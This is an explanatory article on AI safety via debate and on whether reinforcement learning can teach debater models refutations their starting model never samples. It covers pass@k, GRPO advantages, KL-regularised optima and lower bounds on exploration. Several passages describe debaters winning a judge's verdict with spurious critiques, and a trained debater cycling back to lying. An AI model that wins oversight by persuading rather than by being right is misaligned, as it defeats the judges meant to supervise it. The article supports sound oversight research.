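# Whether reinforcement learning can teach AI debaters refutations their starting model never samples

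## How debate training is supposed to find refutations, 2018 to 2024

Debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two copies of a model argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or another model, and training rewards the copy that the judge declares the winner. Researchers hope that the judge will not need to know the subject, because if one debater makes a false claim, the other has a reason to say what is wrong with it, and a specific error is often easier to assess than a whole argument. Debate belongs to "scalable oversight", the search for ways a weaker supervisor can keep control of a stronger system.

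Debate training depends on a debater producing the right refutation when it is needed. Today's debaters are language models, and reinforcement learning trains them on text they generate themselves. The model writes several responses, a judge or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Since 2025 researchers have disagreed about whether this gives a model new solutions or mostly raises the probability of solutions it could already write. For debate, the question is whether a debater that cannot at first spot a certain kind of flaw can learn to spot it by debating.

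### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, introduced the game. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The reward is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by letting a false statement pass. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

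Their example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears one line of attack and reply from the very large tree of things the debaters could have said, rather than a full comparison of the two places. That line can stand in for the whole tree only if each debater chose the best available move at every turn.

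The formal version makes this condition explicit. It replaces the human with a fast algorithm H that reads a question q and the debaters' statements and outputs a verdict. In a debate of two moves, Alice wins if there is a statement x such that H sides with her whatever reply y Bob could make. A real opponent makes only one reply, so a real debate is sure to match this definition only if the opponent finds a reply that defeats x whenever one exists. This is the premise of optimal play. Under that premise, Irving and colleagues prove that debates of polynomial length can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. The same judge working alone could settle only the much smaller class of problems that have fast algorithms.

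One of their illustrations shows how much the argument depends on the premise. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one of the halves is also false. Bob points to a false half, Alice splits it again, and after a manageable number of rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The judge has little to do, but Bob has to know in every round which half contains the error, and if he can't tell, Alice's false total stands.

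Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question. Their theorem assumes optimal play, which they write is out of reach for any practical system, and they know of no theory that explains why self-play (training a model against copies of itself) should converge to it. They also describe how training could cycle. Both debaters become honest and forget how to point out lies because there are none to practise on, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

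The one machine experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) did not require the players to learn to refute. Two players looked at a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and took turns revealing pixels to a classifier acting as judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels and the dishonest player had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. A tree-search program, rather than a trained neural network, played both sides. It tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge freely. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, few enough for a search to consider every legal move. A debater in English has too many possible speeches to list, so a language model has to come up with good ones some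 other way.

### A flawed argument and its refutation

In a small example from number theory, the proposer, meaning the debater who puts forward an answer and argues for it, claims that the product of the first k primes, plus 1, is always prime. The proposer argues that dividing this number, N, by any of the first k primes leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides N, and that since no prime smaller than N divides it, N is prime. The first five values, 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311, are all prime.

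The argument has ruled out only the first k primes as divisors of N, so a larger prime can still divide it. This happens at k = 6, where N = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509. If the critic (the attacking debater) writes this down, it has produced a refutation, a critique that correctly identifies a flaw that makes the argument or the answer wrong. The judge can confirm the factorization with one multiplication. Finding the counterexample takes more effort, because N is prime for k = 1 through 5 and a critic who tests only those cases will miss it.

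The critic might instead write that the argument fails because it assumes there are only finitely many primes. The proposer made no such assumption, but a judge who half remembers Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes might be impressed, because that proof also multiplies primes and adds 1. A critique that names no real flaw but may still win is a spurious critique.

The primes error appears in textbooks, so a strong model has surely seen it. The flaws that matter for oversight are not listed in any textbook, but they too consist of a step that fails and some text, perhaps quite short, that exposes it. A proposer facing an optimal critic would never make the primes claim, because the critic would immediately reply with 59 × 509. If the critic is a trained language model, the outcome depends on how likely the model is to write "59 × 509" or something equally good.

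### How a language model learns from its own samples

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. For example, a run of forty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 1.5%. But many different wordings can express the same refutation, so the critic's success probability, its chance of refuting the argument in one sample, is the sum of the probabilities of all those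 wordings.

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods. The "policy" is the model, viewed as a chooser of actions, and a "rollout" is one complete response sampled during training. After each batch of rollouts, the method adjusts the network to make rewarded responses more probable and penalised ones less so. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out how these updates change the token scores at a single position. Rewarding a response raises the score of each token in it and lowers the scores of all the alternatives. Penalising a response lowers the sampled token's score and raises each alternative's score in proportion to the probability that alternative already had.

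Suppose a critic has written "The argument fails because" and can continue in three ways. The first, with probability 0.70, leads to the remark about finitely many primes. The second, with probability 0.29, leads to a complaint that five examples are too few, which is beside the point because the proposer offered a general proof. The third, with probability 0.01, leads to the larger prime factor. The critic samples the first and loses. The penalty raises the score of the complaint about examples 29 times as much as the score of the true refutation. If the critic had sampled the refutation and won, the update would have raised the refutation's score directly.

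This analysis assumes that training can set the scores at one position independently. In a real network, all prompts share the same parameters, so practice on one flawed argument can improve or worsen the model's response to another. Zhu and colleagues also argue that the directions of the updates stay the same in PPO and GRPO, two algorithms common in this literature. Both limit the size of each step and replace the raw reward with an "advantage", the amount by which a response did better than expected. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each one with the group's average.

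In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older practice, each response's score comes from a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues replaced that network with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known one, or whether a text obeys an instruction such as a length limit. They called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A correct response earns 10 points and an incorrect one earns nothing, with a deduction for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour. Training on about 30,000 prompts raised their 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%.

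Nearly all the evidence on whether reinforcement learning produces new solutions comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a reward reliably means the answer is right. Debaters are rewarded for winning a judge's verdict, which they can do with a spurious critique as well as a valid one.

The reinforcement learning in *Tulu 3* started from a model that had already been fine-tuned twice, the second time on preferences. This is common, and it makes the term "base model" ambiguous. Strictly, a base model has only learned to predict text from a large corpus, but RLVR papers often use the term for whatever model the reinforcement learning started from. For example, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses true base models for mathematics, but for programming it uses an instruction-tuned model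 and one that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system. "Starting model" is the safer term, because a finding that training added nothing to a model of the last kind applies to a model that had already learned from a stronger one.

### Counting successes with pass@k

To tell whether training has added anything, researchers need to know what the starting model could already do, and a single attempt per problem is weak evidence of that. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. It comes from research on program writing. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted it from 2019 work by Kulal and colleagues and gave it its usual form in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2%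 with a hundred.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent samples succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues show three problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten samples give an 84% chance of solving the second, while a hundred samples give a 39% chance of solving the third.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate

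pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k samples that contain no correct one.

Suppose a researcher draws ten critiques of the primes argument from the starting model, and two of them contain a refutation. Then pass@1 is 2/10, or 0.20. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five critiques out of ten, and 56 of them include neither refutation, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Chen and colleagues show that substituting 0.2 for p in the earlier formula, which gives 0.67 here, produces estimates that are too low on average. If all ten critiques of a second flawed argument fail, its estimate is 0 for every k up to 10, and pass@5 for the pair is the average, about 0.39.

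Chen and colleagues note that pass@k describes the result of picking the best of k samples with an oracle that knows which ones are correct. A critic in a debate gets one speech per turn and no oracle, so its record in actual debates is closer to pass@1, and a high pass@k alone does not make it useful. Pass@k at large k still matters because it indicates what reinforcement learning might find and reward if it samples long enough.

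### Three meanings of "never samples"

Readers might conclude from the zero for the second argument that the model never samples a refutation of it. That claim can mean three things, and much of the later dispute is about which of them an experiment has established.

"Never samples" can mean that the probability is exactly zero. This is impossible for a language model sampled without restrictions, because softmax uses exponentials, which are never zero, and so gives every token a positive probability. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite response the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability too. But many sampling programs add restrictions, and *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes the common ones. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens at each step, and top-p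 sampling keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probability of every other token to exactly zero. For example, GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name", so top-p sampling at 0.95 rules out every other next word, including good ones such as "was".

Experiments that measure pass@k routinely truncate sampling in this way. Chen and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.95, as did Yue and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but evaluated one of their two models with top-p at 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens. A refutation that is only rare under the training settings can therefore be impossible to sample under the evaluation settings.

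The sentence can also mean that the probability is positive but too small for any realistic budget. Yue and colleagues note that, with an astronomically large k, even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance of producing a particular twenty-token refutation this way is 1 in 10^100 per attempt, which is too small to count as an ability. Wu and colleagues therefore count a question as accessible to a model only if the model's probability of answering it correctly exceeds a small chosen threshold. Training can then move a question across the threshold without making possible anything that had zero probability before. Whether to call the result a new ability or an amplified old one is partly a choice of words, but how the threshold compares with a training budget is a matter of fact.

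The claim that a model never samples a refutation usually means only that none appeared in the samples drawn. An experiment observes nothing more than this directly, so it can put an upper bound on the probability of sampling a refutation but can't show that the probability is zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 independent samples contain no success, the success probability is below about 0.00037, or 1 in 2,700, with 95% confidence. A model whose true success probability is 1 in 8,192 will have no successes in 8,192 samples about 37% of the time.

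One of their tasks, a set of dice puzzles, shows how misleading a small sample can be. The starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, solved none of the puzzles in up to four attempts each. It solved 2% of them with eight attempts, 48% with 1,024, and all of them with 8,192. Calling a refutation "unsampled" is therefore meaningful only if the number of samples and the sampling settings are also given.

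### Preference training on debates, 2024

Researchers were slow to use debate in training language models. In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic reported that using reinforcement learning to train the company's model Claude for single-turn debates did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first positive result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

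The debates used questions from QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on short stories. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each made an opening speech without seeing the opponent's, then a second speech replying to both openings.

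The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate 2,574 existing debate speeches, about a fifth of them by people and the rest by GPT-4 Turbo. Arnesen and colleagues then trained it with a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. To collect the pairs, they had the model debate itself and sampled two speeches instead of one whenever a chosen side had to speak. Each debate branched into four versions, and the judge's confidence at the end of the branches determined how strongly to prefer one speech over the other. Two rounds of this yielded about 15,000 pairs. This preference training used stored samples, whereas the online reinforcement learning of later debaters keeps sampling from the model as it changes.

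In a tournament among versions of the debater saved at different points in training, the imitation-only version had a win rate of 31% and the fully trained one 67%. Head to head, the trained version won 82.5% of the time. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the imitation-only ones, although the reward did not indicate which answer was correct. Judge accuracy did not improve with models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent.

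The improvement probably did not come from refutation. Arnesen and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge was right 75% of the time, against 77% in real debates. They also trained debaters for a single turn, which left no chance to reply to the opponent, and the judge did as well with one turn as with two. They conclude that either the debaters were not refuting each other in any meaningful way or the judge gained nothing from it. Training did visibly change the use of evidence, and the trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of the imitation-only version. The extra quotation alone could account for many of the additional wins, and it requires no new ability from a model that can already quote.

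The study was not designed to test whether training produced refutations the starting model lacked, and its data cannot settle the question. With two speeches per turn, the preference pairs mostly compare things the model already said fairly often. The model also learned much of its debating style by imitating GPT-4 Turbo, so a good rebuttal after training might have become possible at that stage. Refuting a claim about a story is also easier than refuting the primes argument, because the debater can usually find a contrary passage in the text it has been given, while nothing in the primes argument points to 59. A direct test would have needed a set of flawed arguments, a large and stated number of critiques of each from the model before preference training, and a check on whether the trained debater could refute any argument that all of those critiques had failed to refute.

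## Why a refutation has to be sampled before it can be rewarded

Theoretical work, most of it done by early 2025, helps answer the question that Arnesen and colleagues could not settle with their data. A judge can reward "59 × 509" only after a critic has written it, so when learning can begin depends on the critic's probability of success.

### What a group of rollouts teaches

GRPO, the algorithm that compares each rollout with its group's average, shows the dependence most plainly. Suppose a critic writes G critiques of the same argument, and critique i earns a reward r_i of 1 if it is a refutation and 0 if it is not. (This leaves aside spurious critiques that win.) The group-normalised advantage of critique i is

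A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ is the group's mean reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update multiplies each advantage by the change in the network's weights that would make that critique more probable, and adds up the results.

If m of the G critiques succeed, the mean reward is r̄ = m/G and the standard deviation is σ = √(m(G − m))/G. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that each success then has an advantage of √((G − m)/m) and each failure has one of −√(m/(G − m)), ignoring ε. With one success in eight, the success has an advantage of √7, or about +2.65, and each failure has one of −1/√7, or about −0.38, so the eight advantages sum to zero.

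If all eight critiques fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The update then treats a critique that came within a line of the flaw the same as one that was nonsense. Eight successes also produce a zero-advantage group like this, though in that case the critic has little left to learn.

Some versions of GRPO do not divide by σ. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, its advantage is then 0.875 and each failure's is −0.125, but if all eight fail, every advantage is still zero. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses this version and calls the set of problems with almost no successful rollouts the "dead zone".

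The total update can still be nonzero, because many training objectives include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone screens, this penalty is all that remains of the GRPO objective when a group's rewards are equal. It pulls the model back towards its original behaviour without favouring any of the rollouts. In that study, groups with equal rewards persisted throughout training and tended to become more common.

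An algorithm that compares rewards with a fixed number instead of the group's average could penalise all eight failures. But Zhu and colleagues' analysis implies that most of the probability taken from them would go to other likely critiques, and this critic's other likely critiques are also bad.

All-failed groups also seem to matter in practice. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems with no correct rollout correlated at −0.86 with relative test performance across training checkpoints. This does not prove that these groups caused the poor performance, since a weaker model also fails more often.

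*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several remedies for groups whose rewards are all equal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, detects these groups and resamples them. This keeps the batch full of useful groups, but a refutation with a probability of one in a million will rarely turn up in the replacements either. RL-ZVP builds non-zero advantages from the model's uncertainty at each token. This produces an update, but one that contains no information about which critique was closest to the flaw.

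Even a group with one success gives a noisy update. For a mixed group, the GRPO update is proportional to the average direction that makes the successful responses more likely minus the average direction that makes the failed ones more likely. With one success in eight, the first average comes from a single response. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) analyses this source of noise. GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token of a response. If the successful critique opened with an irrelevant remark about Euclid before giving the factorization, training reinforces the remark as strongly as the factorization.

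### How long a training run waits

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each training step has 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts, and that 5% of the prompts contain a certain kind of flaw. On average, 51.2 rollouts per step then have a chance to refute it. If the critic succeeds in 1 of every 10,000 such rollouts, it averages 0.00512 successes per step, or one in about 195 steps. If it succeeds in 1 in a million, the average wait is about 19,500 steps, or 20 million total rollouts.

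These figures are averages. After 195 steps, a critic with a success probability of 1 in 10,000 still has a 37% chance of having had no success, and it needs about 585 steps for a 95% chance of at least one. Grouping the samples does not prevent the critic from learning from a success when one occurs. Cai and colleagues give the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure as 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, where p is the success probability and G is the group size. For small p this is close to Gp, so doubling a tiny success probability roughly doubles the number of useful groups. The chance is highest at p = 1/2, where 99% of groups of eight are mixed.

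The calculation assumes the flaw is equally hard to refute wherever it occurs, but in practice some arguments will expose it more clearly than others. If the critic succeeds 1% of the time on one in every hundred arguments containing the flaw, and never on the rest, its average success probability is still 1 in 10,000 and the expected wait for a first success is still 195 steps. But that success will come on an easy argument, and the critic will have learned nothing directly about the hard ones.

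Rewarding a refutation once makes it only somewhat more likely. The next success should then come sooner, though updates from other prompts may strengthen or weaken the refutation in the meantime. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) analyses a simplified version of this process, in which each prompt has one correct response and the starting model gives it a likelihood of α. If correct responses are separable from incorrect ones by a margin, a policy-gradient method is guaranteed to reach a chosen level of error within a number of iterations that grows roughly as 1/α. When the correct response starts out a hundred times rarer, that limit is roughly a hundred times higher.

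### What an evaluation can miss

A researcher who samples 256 critiques from the starting model and finds no refutation might expect training to find none. The sample is too small to justify that. The 95% bound that Wu and colleagues calculated for 8,192 samples comes from setting (1 − p)^K, the chance that K samples all fail, to 0.05. For any K it is

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/K), or about 3/K.

Cai and colleagues calculate a bound of 0.0116, or about 1.2%, for K = 256. A critic with that success probability would produce a refutation about once every two steps in the invented training run above.

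If the success probability is only 1 in 1,000, an evaluation with 256 samples has a 77% chance of finding no successes. A 400-step training run with about 20,000 relevant rollouts would produce about 20 successes, or one every 20 steps. Anyone who compared evaluations from before and after training might conclude that the critic had learned a new refutation, even though the starting model could already write it. To support that conclusion, the researcher would have to sample the starting model at least as heavily as training did, with the same sampling settings. Cai and colleagues also caution that the bound assumes independent samples, and they use it to interpret a failed search, not as a guarantee.

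### The ideal end point of training

The arithmetic so far concerns how learning starts. A separate calculation shows where learning would end if the training method found the best possible model.

Many methods maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable training has made each one. The constant β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of response y, and r(y) for its reward. The best model for this objective is

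π\*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective. For any candidate model π, the objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π\* are the same.

So the optimum multiplies each starting probability by a factor that depends on the reward. When the reward is 1 for a refutation and 0 for anything else, all refutations get the same factor. If the starting success probability is c, Wu and colleagues show that the optimal model's success probability is

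c · e^(1/β) / (1 − c + c · e^(1/β)).

The effect on a rare refutation depends strongly on β, as these values show. The waiting times come from the invented run above.

| Starting success probability | Average wait for a success | Optimum with β = 0.2 | Optimum with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 steps | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 195 steps | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19,500 steps | 0.015% | 2.2% |

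With β = 0.2, even perfect optimisation would leave a one-in-a-million refutation too rare to help a critic that gets one speech per turn. A smaller β makes the refutation more likely under the optimal policy. As β approaches zero, that policy approaches the starting model restricted to its correct responses, however rare these were.

Because the probabilities of all correct responses are multiplied by the same factor, their proportions do not change. If the critic starts out refuting the primes argument by citing 59 × 509 a thousand times as often as by an unusual but valid general argument, the ratio is the same at the optimum. A response with zero probability stays at zero. Wu and colleagues also point out that expected pass@k at this optimum cannot be lower than the starting model's for any k, since no prompt's success probability goes down. A trained model that solves fewer problems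 than its starting model at large k is therefore not at this optimum.

The formula describes the ideal critic but not how training would find it. At β = 0.1, if the starting model refutes a flaw 1 time in 10,000, the ideal critic refutes it 69% of the time. But if a training run never samples the refutation, its rewards contain no evidence that refuting the flaw would score better.

### A lower bound on the search

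In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (March 2025), Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi asked how much of this search a better algorithm could avoid. They distinguished the number of responses the algorithm has to sample from the number a judge or program has to score. An algorithm may discard a sampled response without scoring it.

They studied linear softmax models, in which the trained model has the form

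π_θ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β).

Here x is the prompt, φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers describing the response (its features), and θ is a list of d adjustable weights. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A language model with only its last layer trainable is a model of this kind, applied one token at a time, but real training usually adjusts every layer.

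Their result depends on the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the optimal model to its probability under the starting model. Informally, it is the number of responses one must draw from the starting model before a highly rewarded one appears by chance. In the table above, with β = 0.1 and a starting success probability of 1 in 10,000, the coefficient is about 6,900, because the optimal model makes every refutation about 6,900 times more likely.

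Theorem 2.1 applies to any algorithm that works on every problem in a certain class. The weights θ lie within a ball of radius 1, rewards differ by at most 1, the optimal model belongs to the linear softmax family, and the coverage coefficient is at most C. Such an algorithm must either request scores for at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text, or draw a number of samples at least proportional to

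min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C }.

When d is at least 1/β³, the first term is never the smallest, so it can be ignored. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from any model in the family, including partly trained ones.

The proof uses a single prompt, for which only one hidden response earns a reward. The starting model gives that response very rarely and almost always gives a worthless default response instead. The hidden response's features point in an unknown direction, and all other responses have features of zero. A learner can search for the hidden response by brute force in two ways. It can try different values of θ to make the response more likely, but in a space with many dimensions, almost every direction it tries is nearly perpendicular to the correct one. Or it can keep sampling the starting model until the response appears.

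A critic facing a flaw it has never refuted is in a similar position, and the theorem rules out a general method that always escapes that position. It does not predict the length of any particular run. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the second term is only e^5, or about 148, at β = 0.1, but e^25, or about 72 billion, at β = 0.02, so the bound mainly shows how fast the difficulty can grow. The learner in the theorem also receives a response's features only after sampling it, and does not receive the response's exact probability. Foster and colleagues write that lower bounds may be harder to prove for learners that have access to these probabilities.

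### Exploring without waiting for chance

An algorithm must sample more responses when the coverage coefficient is larger, but a judge need not score more of them. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the starting model and requests scores only when their features differ enough from those it has already seen. The number of scores it needs depends on the number of features and the desired accuracy, and does not grow with the coverage coefficient. This would be useful for debate with human judges, since a model can write thousands of critiques for the money that one careful human verdict costs.

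*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block, Foster, Rohatgi and colleagues, December 2024) seems to go further. In its setup, the model receives no outside feedback. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the starting model's probability of writing it, and the goal is a model that reliably gives the starting model's most probable complete response. Among many billions of possible responses, even the most probable one can be too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling.

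Huang and colleagues first prove a lower bound similar to the later one. In the worst case, if an algorithm samples the starting model and sees the probabilities of its samples, the number of samples it needs grows with the coverage coefficient, defined here as the average of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely response. They then show that active exploration can remove this dependence when the family of models has enough structure. For linear softmax models, the number of samples that an algorithm called XPO needs grows only polynomially with the number of features and a few other quantities. In some examples, the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with the number of features, so XPO needs far fewer samples.

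XPO adds a bonus to the training objective that encourages the model to try responses whose rewards are still uncertain. This exploration is powerful when the reward is linear, meaning that each feature of a response adds a fixed amount to it. The learner can then work out how much each feature adds from a modest number of varied responses, and predict that some combination of features would score highly even if it has never sampled a response with that combination.

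The two papers are consistent because they make different assumptions and measure different things. In Huang and colleagues' example, the learner knows the features of every response in advance and may ask for the starting model's probability of any response, whether or not it has sampled it. In the later paper, the learner discovers a response's features only by sampling that response. Huang and colleagues also count samples but not the computation needed to choose each new model. Foster and colleagues show that the amount of computation can be very large. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, neither XPO nor any other algorithm that explores only with models from the linear softmax family can guarantee both few scored responses and a practical running time.

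Other conditions make the 2024 result hard to apply to a critic. It requires the most likely response to be more probable than every alternative by a fixed margin, and Huang and colleagues call the linear result "quite stylized". Its reward also favours the response the starting model already ranks first, whereas an unsampled refutation usually ranks below a great many bad critiques. And the value of a refutation is rarely a sum of separate features, since a critique with the right style and structure is still wrong if its factors are wrong.

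The result does show that a learner need not always wait for a good response to appear by chance, provided the responses it has seen contain information about those it has not. PPO and online DPO, which Foster and colleagues classify as passive explorers, do not deliberately use this information. They sample from the current model and reinforce what works.

Breaking a response into steps can also shorten the wait. Suppose a refutation has twenty steps and the optimal model makes each step twice as likely as the starting model does. The whole refutation is then 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm for which the computation needed depends on the ratio at each step, here two, rather than the ratio for the whole refutation. The algorithm must be able to return to a partial response and sample new continuations from there, and the optimal model must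 have a suitable step-by-step form. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* reaches a similar conclusion about rewards for individual steps. The number of scored responses needed to go below the starting model's error rate can grow exponentially when the only reward comes at the end, but with rewards for each step it grows in proportion to the response's length multiplied by a token-level measure of the starting model's likelihoods.

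For the primes argument, this would mean crediting a critic for testing k = 6 even if it then failed to factor 30,031. But somebody has to know that testing k = 6 was progress. *Max Out GRPO Signal* starts rollouts partway through a reference solution and finds that the success rate rises almost steadily as the given part gets longer. That works for problems with known solutions, but debate is most useful for arguments whose flaws nobody has found yet.

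### What shared weights change

All prompts share the network's weights, so training can change the probability of a response that has never been sampled. The simple argument that a response must appear before training can make it more likely treats each response's probability as if it were adjusted separately. When all eight critiques sampled for a prompt fail, that group contributes nothing to the update, but the other 127 prompts in the batch still change the weights, and with them the probability of every critique the network could write.

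Under the linear softmax formula, rewarding one critique can raise the probability of another that the model has never sampled. Suppose rewarding a critique of one argument changes the weights by Δθ. For another argument x′ and a never-sampled critique y′, the score inside the exponential changes by ⟨Δθ, φ(x′, y′)⟩/β. If y′ shares features with the rewarded critique, its score rises, and its probability rises too unless competing critiques gain more. This cannot happen in the proof of Theorem 2.1, because there is only one prompt and the features of all the other responses are zero. The proof therefore does not show how often practice on one problem helps with another.

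Suppose a critic also trains on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula gives primes for n = 0 through 39 but fails at n = 40, where it gives 1,681 = 41 × 41. If the critic already refutes this claim in 5% of its samples by testing more values and factoring the results, training will reward both habits.

The refutation of the original primes argument needs the same habits. The critic has to go on to k = 6 after five successful cases and then factor 30,031. If the starting model does each with probability 1 in 1,000, its success probability is 1 in a million, and the average wait in the invented run is 19,500 steps. If practice on other arguments raises each probability to 1 in 10, the critic becomes ten thousand times more likely to write "59 × 509" before it has ever done so. Its success probability is then 1 in 100, and the average wait falls to about two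 steps.

Sharing can also do harm. If most of the flawed arguments in training fail on their first few cases, the critic may learn to stop testing early, and a refutation that depends on the sixth case becomes rarer. Sharing doesn't help with a flaw whose refutation has nothing in common with any rewarded critique, so the original waiting times still apply there.

Cai and colleagues limit their zero-advantage derivation to the reward-driven term for a single prompt, and say that it does not describe every way a model's internal representations might change. The carryover from practice on one kind of flaw to another depends on the network and the mix of training problems. Only experiments can measure it, most directly those that start from problems the model almost never solves.

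## April 2025: the pass@k study that found no new solutions

In April 2025 Yue and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, published a comparison of language models before and after RLVR, allowing each model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. With a single attempt, the trained models did much better. As the number of attempts grew, the starting models caught up and usually went ahead. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, and that the models had lost the ability to solve some problems they could solve before.

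Shao and colleagues had already seen this pattern in 2024 while developing GRPO, as Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) note. According to Yue and colleagues, that earlier work covered only one instruction-tuned model and two mathematics benchmarks. The 2025 study was much broader, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2025) made it a runner-up for its best paper award. The award committee called it a "critically important negative finding".

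### Models, tasks and sampling

The mathematics experiments started from true base models: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for mathematics, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For the main comparison, Yue and colleagues used trained versions released by other groups. Most came from SimpleRLZoo, an open project that used GRPO to train base models on GSM8K and on MATH, a collection of competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. Two others, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, scored highly on AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest.

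For programming, the main trained model was CodeR1-Zero, which started from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and trained for 832 steps on about 12,000 problems. A larger model, DeepCoder-14B, started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The hardest programming test was LiveCodeBench, with 279 problems from August 2024 to January 2025. For visual reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on geometry problems with diagrams, then answered mathematical questions about images. Yue and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions because they are easy to guess.

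Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. Responses could run to 16,384 tokens, or about twice that for the DeepCoder pair. Base models often produce badly formatted or meaningless text without worked examples, so if anything this choice put them at a disadvantage. Each model generated 128 samples per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 (500 test problems from MATH) and Minerva (university-level science and mathematics questions), and 1,024 per problem on the contests AIME24 and AMC23.

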